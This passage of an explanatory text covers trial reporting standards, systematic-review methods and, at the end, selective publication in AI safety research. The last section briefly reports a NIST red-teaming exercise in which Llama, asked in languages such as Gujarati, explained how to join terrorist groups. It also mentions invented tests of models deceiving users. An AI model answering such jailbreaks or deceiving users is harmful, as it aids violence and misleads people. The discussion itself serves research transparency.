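Item 14 requires authors to define outcomes by stating the measurement, the form in which they analyse it, how they summarise it for each group, and the time point. An outcome defined only as "knee pain from 0 to 100 at 12 weeks" would still let the investigators compare average final scores, average changes since the start, or the share of patients whose pain fell by half. In recent samples of trials from particular fields, about two thirds of papers did not define the primary outcome completely.

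Item 10 requires authors to declare important changes made after the trial began, with reasons. This would expose the outcome switching that Goldacre's team found by comparing papers with protocols and registries. It also lets investigators defend a legitimate change. In one of the manual's examples, a monitoring board that didn't know which group was which saw that fewer patients were dying than expected, so the investigators added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart disease.

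CONSORT item 20 replaces the phrase "double blind" with a list of who did not know which treatment each patient received. Researchers surveyed investigators from 200 "double-blind" trials and found 18 combinations of blinded people. In about one in five trials, the patients, the staff treating them or the people collecting the data had not been blinded. A reader who sees "double blind" may wrongly assume that nobody's expectations could have affected results such as pain scores.

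Items 16 and 23 cover early stopping. Investigators who test the data repeatedly, and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, have more than a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective. With five equally spaced tests, the chance is about 14%. The manual gives 19%, the standard figure for ten tests. In a review of 143 trials that had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, the median relative risk was 0.47, and the trials with the fewest events reported the largest benefits. The papers on 48 of these trials did not report whether a stopping rule had informed the decision to stop.

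For binary outcomes, such as whether a patient is admitted to hospital, CONSORT item 26 requires both the relative and the absolute effect. In Kaiser's analysis of oseltamivir, hospital admissions fell from 1.7% to 0.7%, a relative reduction of about 60% but an absolute reduction of only one admission per 100 patients. Doctors and the public tend to overestimate a benefit when they see only the relative figure.

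### Following the participants

The flow diagram shows how many people entered each stage of a trial and why others left. For the knee-pain trial, the top box might show 320 people assessed for eligibility. A box to the side would show that 75 of them did not meet the criteria, 35 declined and 10 were excluded for other reasons, a total of 120. The diagram would then divide the remaining 200 into two columns.

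| Stage | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Allocated to the group | 100 | 100 |
| Received the allocated treatment | 98 | 99 |
| Lost to follow-up by 12 weeks | 18 | 6 |
| Analysed for the primary outcome | 82 | 94 |

The uneven losses could make an ineffective drug look effective. Suppose the drug does nothing and both groups would have had average pain scores of 50 if everyone had stayed. If the 18 people who left the drug group would have averaged 65, the 82 who remained average about 47. The drug then appears to lower pain by 3 points, if those who left the placebo group were typical.

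Totals can hide this pattern. In *Effect of Outpatient Rehabilitation on Functional Mobility After Single Total Knee Arthroplasty*, the investigators randomised 386 patients to four groups and analysed 363, a loss of only 6%. But they excluded 3 of 95 patients from the control group and 9 of 99 from one treatment group.

A flow diagram can also contradict a paper's description of its analysis. *Unrestricted kinematic alignment offers limited functional benefit over mechanical alignment* compares two ways of positioning an artificial knee. The surgeons randomised 379 patients but analysed only 50 from each group, because the other 279 did not have two years of follow-up. The paper calls this an intention-to-treat analysis, which should include everyone randomised. Many of the missing patients may have joined too recently, which would be less worrying than dropping out. Even so, a reader who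 saw only "intention-to-treat" would not guess that nearly three quarters of the patients were missing. By comparison, *Group sequential designs in pragmatic trials* reports that a British trial of total and partial knee replacement had five-year results for 464 of its 528 patients.

### Harms

The number of side effects recorded in a trial depends on how the investigators look for them. If they ask every patient about dizziness at each visit, they will find more of it than if they wait for patients to mention it. Yet of 184 drug trials published in four leading journals in 2015 and 2016, 28% gave no details of how the investigators collected data on harms, and 89% did not report who decided whether the drug had caused them.

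CONSORT has had a separate extension for harms since 2004, updated in 2022, and the 2025 checklist includes several of its requirements. Authors must now explain how they defined and assessed harms, give the follow-up dates for harms as well as benefits, and report all harms in each group. Hopewell and colleagues strongly discourage reporting only the harms that pass some threshold, such as a minimum frequency. They also recommend describing how investigators grouped individual events into categories.

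These details would have helped readers of two papers discussed earlier. In the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib, the investigators counted stomach problems over a longer period than heart attacks, and reporting both sets of follow-up dates would have made this obvious. In Study 329, a definition of "emotional lability" would have shown that the category included suicidal thoughts.

The extension did not achieve this by itself. In an overview of 13 reviews that used the 2004 version to assess trials, only 40% of trials defined each harm they reported and 44% explained how investigators collected the information. Even a paper that fully describes its methods may omit particular harms. When researchers reanalysed individual patients' data from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, they found important harms that the published reports had omitted.

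### From 1996 to 2025

CONSORT grew out of two separate proposals from 1994, and its first version appeared in 1996. The 2001 revision had 22 items and came with a manual that explained each one. The 2010 version had 25, including new ones on registration, access to the protocol, and funding.

For the 2025 version, Hopewell and colleagues surveyed 317 people, including 198 statisticians, epidemiologists or other methodologists and 17 patient representatives. Thirty experts then discussed the results. The team added seven items, including ones on missing data, the treatment patients actually received, and how patients were involved in planning the trial. It also moved registration, the protocol and funding into a new open-science group near the top of the checklist, and added data sharing. Readers can use these items to find the original plan and, if the data are available, repeat the analysis.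 But CONSORT covers only what a paper states, so authors who share no data can comply by saying so.

A similar guideline for protocols, SPIRIT, first appeared in 2013. Ethics committees, funders and regulators rely on protocols, but these often omit important elements, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. The SPIRIT and CONSORT teams merged in 2020 and updated the two guidelines together. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for a protocol. The teams matched the wording of the two checklists where they overlap. If the knee-pain investigators follow both, they will define their primary outcome in the same terms before and after the trial, which makes a switch easier to spot.

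### Endorsement and enforcement

More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, but endorsement can mean as little as a sentence of support in the instructions to authors. Some journals require authors to submit a completed checklist. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually* reports that dozens had adopted this policy. Enforcement also requires somebody at the journal to check that the information is in the paper and ask for whatever is missing.

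Most of the evidence concerns journals' endorsement of CONSORT. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Lucy Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012; not the Erick Turner who studied antidepressants) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Papers in endorsing journals did better than those in other journals on 25 of 27 measures of completeness, but the difference was statistically significant on only five. They were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) and 1.59 times as likely to describe how the investigators generated the random sequence, but no better at describing the treatments.

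None of the evaluations was a randomised trial, so endorsement may not have caused the difference. A journal with careful editors may be more likely both to endorse CONSORT and to publish complete papers. Three of the review's authors had also led CONSORT's development. The review acknowledges these weaknesses and concludes only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting. It could not assess enforcement, because too few journals described what they did with the checklist.

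Reporting has since improved but remains poor. One analysis of more than 176,000 trials found that the share describing allocation concealment rose from 5.1% in 1966–1990 to 19.3% in 2010–2018. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 trials and found that average compliance with CONSORT rose from 27% before 1990 to 57% after 2010. The trend is more reliable than the percentages, since three models in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* scored the same 20 papers at 81%, 64% and 55%.

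Researchers have also used randomised trials to test ways of improving compliance with reporting guidelines. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* is the protocol for a trial in which journals reminded some peer reviewers to check ten important and often neglected items. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) report its results, and those of a similar trial for published protocols, in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Neither trial found that the reminders made the published articles more complete.

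Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, tested an approach closer to enforcement, in which a CONSORT expert checked 12 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* for missing information while 12 others went through the usual process. The checked papers became more complete. With only 24 manuscripts, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but it makes sense that a specific request from the journal would work better than a general reminder to a reviewer. Expert checking also takes more resources, because a journal must pay or persuade somebody with the right expertise to read every trial.

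### Spin in complete reports

A paper can include every checklist item and still mislead readers. *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron et al., 2010) examined 72 trials whose primary outcome was not significant. It found spin, the flattering presentation of a disappointing result, in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles. Spin typically meant emphasising a significant secondary outcome or subgroup, or treating the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments were equally good.

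In the knee-pain trial, the authors could report every number correctly, including a non-significant result for pain and its confidence interval in a table, and still conclude in the abstract that the drug "offers a promising option for patients with stiffness". Many doctors read only the abstract, so this conclusion may influence them more than the table does. Anyone can check whether a confidence interval is present, but an editor has to judge whether a hopeful sentence breaks Item 29, which requires an interpretation consistent with the results.

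A fully reported trial can still be unsound. Investigators who allocated patients by date of birth, which lets doctors predict the next treatment, could describe this honestly and satisfy the relevant items. Hopewell and colleagues therefore warn against using CONSORT to score a trial's quality. Systematic reviewers use the reported details to judge the risk of bias separately.

A reporting guideline also improves only the papers that are published. If all 12 published papers in the example of forty knee-pain trials complied fully with CONSORT, their average effect would still be 0.37 instead of the true 0.20, because the other 28 trials would still be unpublished.

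## Systematic reviews: Cochrane methods, risk-of-bias tools and GRADE

A paper that meets every CONSORT item still describes only one trial, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what all the trials found. In a systematic review, reviewers search for, select and appraise all the studies on a question, using methods they set in advance. They are also well placed to notice missing results, because they look for every trial and can compare each paper with its registry entry.

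Cochrane, the network behind the oseltamivir review, is named after Archie Cochrane, a British epidemiologist. In 1979 he criticised his profession for not having organised critical, regularly updated summaries of all the relevant randomised trials in each specialty. Iain Chalmers and his colleagues in Oxford were already collecting the trials on pregnancy and childbirth. Several of these, the first published in 1972, had tested a short course of steroids for women about to give birth too early. Together they showed that steroids prevented many deaths among premature babies, but nobody published a systematic review of them until 1989, when many obstetricians were still not using the treatment. Chalmers opened the Cochrane Centre in Oxford in 1992, and the international network followed in 1993.

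### From protocol to summary table

Cochrane (2023) lists 75 standards for conducting a new review. To reduce bias, reviewers first publish a protocol with their question and methods (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024, *Starting a review*). If the knee-pain trials used three questionnaires at four visits, a reviewer who chose among them after seeing the results could make the drug look better or worse, just as an investigator could. Reviewers outside Cochrane usually register their plans in PROSPERO, a public database at the University of York.

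The reviewers then search trial registries and databases of journal articles, such as MEDLINE and Embase. They may need a separate search for harms, because a rare side effect may show up only in observational studies, which the main part of the review excludes. Cochrane requires a suitable search whenever reviewers set different eligibility criteria for harms.

For the knee-pain drug, the searches might produce 1,800 records. Two people independently read the titles and abstracts, discard the clearly irrelevant ones, and read the remaining papers in full. They compare their decisions and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. They might end up with 12 published trials and 28 registry entries without results. Two people then copy each trial's methods and results into a standard form, write to the investigators for anything missing, and rate the risk of bias in each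 result.

If the trials are similar enough, the reviewers pool them. In the simplest method, each trial's weight is 1/s², where s is its standard error. The table shows three invented trials of the drug.

| Patients per arm | Estimate | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 12.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 50 | 19% |
| 400 | 0.18 | 200 | 76% |

The weighted average of the estimates is 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.34. This method assumes that the drug has the same true effect in every trial. Reviewers often prefer a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary. They estimate the variance of the true effects, τ², and weight each trial by 1/(s² + τ²). If τ² is 0.02, the smallest trial's share of the total weight rises from 5% to 13%, and the average rises to 0.28 (0.05 to 0.50). A random-effects model describes the uncertainty more accurately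 when the true effects differ. But it also gives small trials more weight, and selective publication exaggerates their published results most.

In the last step, the reviewers make a summary of findings table, with a row for each important benefit and harm. Each row gives the size of the effect and a rating of how certain the reviewers are about it.

### RoB 2

In 2008, Cochrane introduced its first tool for rating risk of bias. *RoB 2* (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's problems and its replacement. Reviewers using the old tool rated few trials as low risk and many as "unclear", and they disagreed about whether a trial without blinding was automatically at high risk.

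RoB 2 divides bias into five domains. In each one, reviewers answer fairly factual "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. The table applies the tool to the knee-pain trial from the previous section, which lost 18 of 100 patients on the drug and 6 of 100 on placebo.

| Source of bias | Evidence from the trial | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer generated the sequence and an outside pharmacy kept it secret | Low |
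| Departures from the intended treatment | Patients and doctors did not know who had the placebo, and 197 of 200 patients received what they were allocated | Low |
| Missing outcome data | Three times as many patients left the drug group | High |
| Measurement of the outcome | Patients rated their own pain without knowing their treatment | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | The registry fixed the questionnaire and date, but no analysis plan is available | Some concerns |

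An algorithm turns the answers in each domain into a proposed rating. For missing data it works as follows:

1. Are data available for nearly all the patients? For a pain score, 95% is often enough, and a yes gives a low rating. Here the figure is 88%, so the reviewers continue.
2. Is there evidence that the missing data did not bias the result, such as an analysis showing that it barely changes under different assumptions about the missing patients? A yes gives a low rating. This trial has no such evidence.
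3. Could the chance of a score being missing depend on what the score would have been? If a measuring device broke down, the answer is no and the rating is low. Patients in pain may give up on a trial, so here the answer is yes.
4. Is it likely that it did? A no gives "some concerns" and a yes gives "high". Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in the short guide *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, list unequal losses between the groups as one reason to answer yes.

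The overall rating is normally the worst of the five domain ratings, so this result is at high risk. "Some concerns" in several domains can also make the overall rating high. Reviewers may override the algorithm if they give a reason.

The rating applies to one result, not the whole trial. Cochrane gives the example of an outcome that has little missing data early in a trial and much more six months later. In the knee-pain trial, the result for pain at four weeks might therefore be at low risk of bias.

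Sterne and colleagues dropped the "unclear" rating in RoB 2. If a large trial by an experienced team does not describe how it generated the random sequence, reviewers can usually answer "probably yes" when asked whether the sequence was random. For the oseltamivir reports, Jefferson's team instead counted any missing detail as high risk. RoB 2's approach is more reasonable for journal articles, which often omit methods that the investigators did use. But it also gives teams with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt, and some will not deserve it. RoB 2 is stricter about other gaps, and a paper that does not report how many patients are missing will usually be rated high risk.

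The domains are based partly on evidence about which flaws change results, such as the link between poor allocation concealment and larger effects. The full guidance from Cochrane (2019) cites a combined analysis in which trials with an inadequate or unclear random sequence also exaggerated effects, by 7% on average.

Sterne and colleagues left trial funding out of their risk-of-bias tool, although company funding is associated with different results. They argue that funding causes bias only through the tool's five domains, for instance by encouraging investigators to report the better of two analyses. A reviewer who has only the journal article may be unable to detect this, and the funding might then be the only warning. Cochrane encourages reviewers to consider conflicts of interest separately but does not require it.

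RoB 2 is only for randomised trials. For studies in which doctors or patients chose the treatment, reviewers use a related tool, ROBINS-I, which also covers differences between the groups before treatment began.

### ROB-ME and missing results

Reviewers can apply RoB 2 only to results that are available to them. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool for rating the risk of bias from missing results in a meta-analysis. Erick Turner, who led the antidepressant comparison, co-wrote the paper.

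Which tool applies depends on whether the trial reported a result the reviewers can use. Suppose a trial measured depression on three scales but reported only one. If the reviewers accept any of the three, they use RoB 2 to judge whether the investigators picked the scale with the most favorable result. If they accept only the Hamilton scale and the trial reported another, the result they need is missing, and they use ROB-ME to assess the risk of bias from its absence.

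Reviewers first choose which meta-analyses to assess. They then draw up a grid, with a row for each trial and a column for each meta-analysis, and mark which results they have. For each empty cell they look for an explanation. Page and colleagues describe several suspicious patterns:

- The registry entry names an outcome that no report mentions.
- A paper gives deaths from heart disease but not deaths from all causes, which the investigators must also have counted.
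- The investigators planned to report heart attacks and strokes separately, but published only a combined figure that happened to be significant.
- A paper gives the number of side effects for the whole trial without dividing them between the groups.

Some gaps have innocent explanations, such as a faulty instrument or the end of a grant.

Next, the reviewers consider whether there may be trials they have not found, and then answer eight questions. Four are about the trials they know about, and whether adding the missing results would noticeably change the average. The other four are about trials the search may have missed, and reviewers can use funnel plots and selection models to help answer them. An algorithm again uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, high risk or some concerns.

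With reboxetine, before Pfizer released the missing data, a reviewer using ROB-ME would have had no difficulty in giving the meta-analysis a high rating.

Page and colleagues expect comparing known trials with their plans to be the most laborious part and the most valuable, because reviewers can estimate the effect of a known gap more easily than that of an unknown number of hidden trials. Registration therefore makes the tool much more useful. If reviewers include only trials that were registered before they started, they cannot miss a trial because of its result. They may still lack the result itself, and excluding unregistered trials could remove a lot of older evidence.

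### GRADE

RoB 2 and ROB-ME each deal with one kind of problem. GRADE combines these problems with others in a single rating of how confident the reviewers are in the evidence on an outcome. International organisations including WHO recommend it, as does NICE in Britain. There are four levels:

| Certainty | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very probably close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate, but may be quite different |
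| Low | The true effect may well be quite different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably quite different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a rating of high certainty. Reviewers lower the rating by one level for each serious problem, or by two for a very serious one. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists the five possible reasons for lowering it, shown here with examples from the knee-pain drug.

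| Reason to lower certainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Most of the weight comes from trials that lost many patients |
| Inconsistency | Some trials find a large benefit and others find none, with no clear explanation |
| Indirectness | The trials enrolled people in their forties, and the advice is for people in their eighties |
| Imprecision | The confidence interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and none |
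| Publication bias | The registries list many completed trials without results |

Reviewers can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, which normally start at low. One reason is a very large effect, which ordinary differences between patients are unlikely to explain. Another is a risk or benefit that grows steadily with the dose. The third is that the likely biases would have hidden the effect, for example if doctors gave a drug to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest.

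The observational evidence that oseltamivir prevents deaths in severe influenza does not clearly meet any of these conditions. Its GRADE rating therefore stays at low, or drops to very low if reviewers think that counting early deaths as untreated made the drug look protective.

By 2025 the guidance on GRADE had become difficult to follow. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) describes more than 20 years of separate papers, some out of date. Guyatt and his colleagues therefore wrote a seven-part summary of the essentials, beginning with *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025). A new online GRADE Book is also replacing the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, so reviewers can choose between Core GRADE and the GRADE Book.

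*Core GRADE 4* (2025) covers risk of bias and publication bias. Reviewers first classify each trial as low or high risk. If high-risk trials carry much of the weight and their results differ from those of the low-risk trials, reviewers have a reason to lower the rating. If the two groups agree, the flaws probably had little effect on the results.

Reviewers should suspect publication bias when the evidence consists of small, company-funded trials. The antidepressant trials Turner studied fit this description well, but so would many sets of trials with none missing. Reviewers can therefore use the rule to identify where hidden trials are likely, but not to determine whether any exist.

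### Reboxetine rated twice

Reboxetine is an example of how missing trials affect both the estimated effect and the certainty rating. For remission from depression, the published trials gave an odds ratio of roughly 2.5 against placebo, while all the trials together gave 1.17 (0.91 to 1.51).

A summary table also needs the absolute effect. If 30% of patients go into remission on placebo, the published odds ratio means 22 more remissions per 100 patients treated. The complete data give 3 more, with a confidence interval from 2 fewer to 9 more. The example assumes that the guideline panel would consider 5 more remissions per 100 worthwhile, that the trials were well run, and that the published ones agreed with each other.

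| Step | Published trials only | All trials |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High, because the trials were randomised | High, for the same reason |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change, because the remission results were similar enough to pool |
| Indirectness | No change, because the patients had depression and remission matters to them | No change |
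| Imprecision | Lower by one, because there are too few patients | Lower by one, because the interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and none |
| Publication bias | Lower by one, because there are few trials and the manufacturer paid for them | No change, because the manufacturer has released most of the missing data |
| Certainty | Low | Moderate |
| Extra remissions per 100 | 22 | 3 |

The published trials gave a statistically significant but imprecise result. They included fewer than 600 people, 14% of the patients in the comparison with placebo. A single trial would need about 700 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in remission from 30% to 40%. Very large effects found in so few patients also often shrink when more data arrive.

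So a reviewer in 2009 who followed the guidance could have concluded from the journals alone that the evidence was weak. That would have been a useful warning, but the table would still have shown 22 extra remissions, because lowering the certainty rating does not change the estimate. A reviewer who did not suspect publication bias would have left the rating at moderate, the same as for the complete data, even though the estimated benefit was seven times as large.

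The complete table would have other rows, including one for side effects. Core GRADE also allows separate rows for subgroups if there is good evidence that a treatment works differently in them, according to a summary of the series on the health information forum HIFA (2025). Hospital patients, who seemed to benefit more from reboxetine, might need their own row.

### Whether the ratings are reliable

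Two reviewers who rate the same trial should reach the same answer. Researchers usually measure agreement between reviewers with kappa, which corrects for chance. If two reviewers agree on 60% of trials and would have agreed on 40% by chance, kappa is (60 − 40)/(100 − 40), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people independently apply RoB 2 to the primary outcomes of a random sample of trials. Agreement on the overall rating was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.16), even though the tool's signalling questions were partly meant to make ratings more consistent. Critics blame the tool's complexity, since one domain can involve up to seven questions.

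In a later test on 16 trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis, raters agreed better after they had written instructions on how to answer each question for that review. Cochrane reviewers also rate trials in pairs and discuss their differences, so a published rating does not depend on one person, though a different pair might have reached a different answer. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor*, by Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, examined reviews from 2019 to May 2021 and found that many teams did not use the tool properly.

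Agreement between raters has been better with GRADE. In 2013 Reem Mustafa and colleagues, several of them members of the GRADE group, found that pairs of people using GRADE agreed much more closely than pairs who rated the same evidence using only their own judgement. Cochrane recommends that two people grade the evidence independently and then reach a consensus.

People can agree and still be wrong, so a better test is whether high-certainty estimates change less as new trials appear. In 2016, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues took questions that later trials had largely settled, gave experienced reviewers only the earlier trials, and asked them to grade the evidence. The grades were poor predictors of which estimates would remain stable. This may be partly because the researchers chose only questions that eventually had high-certainty answers. Many low-certainty findings never attract good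 trials, and those may be the least reliable. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "high" as a guarantee or "low" as a sign that an estimate is wrong.

Two reviewers might disagree about a rating, but readers can still learn from it because the reasons appear beside it. If a review downgrades the evidence on reboxetine for publication bias, a reader who knows that the company has since released its data can reverse the downgrade.

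### Slow and repetitive reviews

Systematic reviews take a long time to produce. In a sample of 195 registered reviews, the average time from registration to publication was 67 weeks. Reviews also go out of date. Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 of them and found that, within two years, new evidence important enough to call for an update had appeared for 23. For 7, it had appeared before the review was published.

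Some teams now produce living reviews, which they update as each new trial appears. This suits questions on which trials arrive quickly, as they did for COVID-19 treatments, but it commits reviewers to years of work. Faster searching would not have helped much with oseltamivir, because the Cochrane team spent most of the four years waiting for Roche's reports.

Other topics have too many reviews. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues counted 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression published between 2007 and early 2014. In 54 of these, at least one author worked for the drug's manufacturer. Only one of the 54 included a negative statement about the drug in its abstract's conclusions, compared with 57 of the other 131. Companies can therefore influence what doctors read about a drug through reviews as well as trials.

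Repeating a review is sometimes useful. Two teams analysed the unpublished comparisons of reboxetine with SSRIs and reached different conclusions, and readers of only one review would not have known this. A second review is most informative if the team explains why it is repeating the work and publishes its data, so that others can find the source of any disagreement. A public register of protocols also helps, because a team can check whether somebody else has already started the same review.

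### Fabricated trials

Reviewers who use the usual tools assume that the trials took place. A Cochrane review reported favourable results for high doses of the drug mannitol in patients with severe head injuries, based on three trials by the same investigator. In 2007 Ian Roberts, who had co-written the review, and two colleagues reported that they could not confirm that the trials had ever happened.

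RoB 2 is poor at detecting fabricated trials, because somebody who invents a trial can also invent a perfect method of randomisation. Reviewers using the tool check whether the groups were suspiciously similar at the start, but they have to trust the report to answer most of its questions.

A newer tool, INSPECT-SR, is meant to fill this gap. Reviewers use it to look for warning signs such as a retraction, a registry entry that does not fit the trial's dates, or impossible numbers. While developing it, the researchers tried 72 possible checks on trials in 50 Cochrane reviews. They found no relationship between their concerns about a trial and its risk-of-bias rating, so a reviewer who relied on the older risk-of-bias tool would not have noticed the problem trials. They tested only meta-analyses of five trials or fewer, so they could not show how much problem trials distort larger meta-analyses.

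Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* explains that reviewers using INSPECT-SR do not have to assume or prove misconduct. This is fair to readers, who should not have to rely on a doubtful trial during a long investigation, but it may be unfair to honest investigators, because careless reporting can produce some of the same warning signs. Reviewers can reduce this unfairness by asking the investigators for an explanation and by reporting the average both with and without the trial. In 2025 the developers submitted the tool to Cochrane for formal endorsement.

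Even careful checks of a paper may miss most fabrication. John Carlisle, an editor of *Anaesthesia*, examined more than 500 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020. He judged that 44% of the trials for which he had individual patients' data contained false data, compared with 2% of those for which he had only the manuscript. The gap exaggerates the benefit of seeing patients' data, because he was more likely to request them if he was already suspicious. But some signs of fabrication, such as blocks of numbers copied from one patient to another, can't be seen in a table of averages.

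### Money and access

Cochrane has had to do this work with less money. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research had for years funded the British editorial groups that produced many of Cochrane's reviews, but it ended that funding in March 2023. Cochrane UK, the national centre, closed a year later. The institute continued to pay for reviews through other programmes, and Cochrane moved more of its editing to a central team, which may be more efficient and apply the standards more evenly. But a grant for one new review does not cover updating old ones or spending years pursuing a company for its trial reports.

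Completing the reviews of reboxetine and oseltamivir required the manufacturers' data, which more money alone would not have provided. The reviewers knew that trials were missing and roughly how many patients had taken part, but they could not work out the results. Identifying what is missing is one of the main things a systematic review adds to a collection of papers, because it gives people a specific list of results to demand instead of a general suspicion.

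IQWiG seems to have obtained data faster than Cochrane's reviewers partly because it had more influence over drug companies. Pfizer released most of its data within months of IQWiG's preliminary report, perhaps because IQWiG's assessments affect which drugs German health insurers pay for. Cochrane's reviewers had no such power over Roche and waited much longer.

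## Unpublished and selectively reported results in AI safety research

Empirical AI safety research uses experiments to find out whether AI systems behave dangerously and whether precautions work. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of study, with a result that might never reach readers.

| Kind of study | Typical experiment | Result that might go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Send a model 200 requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it fulfils | The model refuses in English but helps in Gujarati |
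| Test of a training method | Train one copy of a model with a new method and one without, then compare how often they deceive users | The method makes no difference |
| Interpretability study | Look for activity inside the model that predicts when it will give a false answer | The signal disappears on new questions |
| Human trial | Randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model's help | The model helps with a task its developer had called safe |

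AI companies do much of AI safety research on their own models, which they can examine before release. Universities, government bodies and nonprofits such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, also contribute, but they usually have less access to the models.

In medicine, ethics committees and regulators listed trials before anyone knew the results, so researchers could measure how many went unpublished. No regulator holds such a list for AI safety experiments. A developer can run an evaluation in an afternoon, reword the questions and run it again without asking anyone's permission or preregistering the plan. As a result, nobody can calculate what share of the experiments goes unpublished.

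Outsiders who rate the companies face the same problem. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index, relying largely on public documents and the companies' own disclosures. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Reviewers in this position can't easily tell a company that tests its models and keeps the results private from one that does little testing.

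### An unpublished government study

The clearest case of a finished study that stayed unpublished comes from a US government agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation, ran an exercise in which about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation, reports that the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, they asked Meta's Llama model in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati how to join terrorist groups, and it explained how.

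NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and writes that the report documented the vulnerabilities and how the participants had exploited them. The reason is less certain. Several people told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

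If officials withheld the report because its subject was politically awkward, they might have done so whatever the participants had found. That would not be publication bias as defined earlier, but readers would still lose the results. NIST has since published findings from another exercise in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, so it does not withhold all research of this kind. Press coverage of the first study only partly replaces the report, because a count of successful attacks means little without the number of failed attempts.

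### What researchers inside the companies say

Accounts from OpenAI appear to conflict. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay that collects statements from current and former employees, quotes Calvin French-Owen, who wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI does not publish most of its safety work. It also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who says the company publishes most of its research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

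Both could be right. French-Owen was describing a large group who worked mostly on practical problems such as hate speech, abuse and self-harm, while Gao was referring to a much smaller body of research. But Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. Gao concedes that he may be unusually good at ignoring such pressure, and that a typical colleague attempting the same work might disagree with him.

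Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind after seven years, gives a similar account of the company in *Career Update* (2025). He writes that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". Because he kept publishing steadily, outsiders could not see the difficulty. If publication depends on a researcher's persistence, the unpublished work will come disproportionately from people who cannot risk annoying their employer.

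In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The rules included an embargo of up to six months on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement to convince several members of staff before publishing. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the company replied that it still shares a lot of research but acknowledged changing its policy. Together with Carlini's account, this makes the tightening itself well established.

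The more serious claim is that Google DeepMind's decisions about what to publish depended on the results. According to former researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company held back work showing its own models performing worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily adds that the company blocked some papers on other systems' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile. This would be publication bias in the strict sense, and it would make AI models in general, not only Google's, look safer than they are. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and nobody outside the company can compare the blocked papers with the approved ones.

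Accounts of Anthropic are more favourable. Two of its researchers, asked in 2023 and again around 2025 for the essay on closed-door research, said staff were largely free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work involved, and so did not publish everything. The first said Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, had heard much the same from people at every level of the company, though he admitted he had received special assurances.

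### OpenAI's research on the effects of AI

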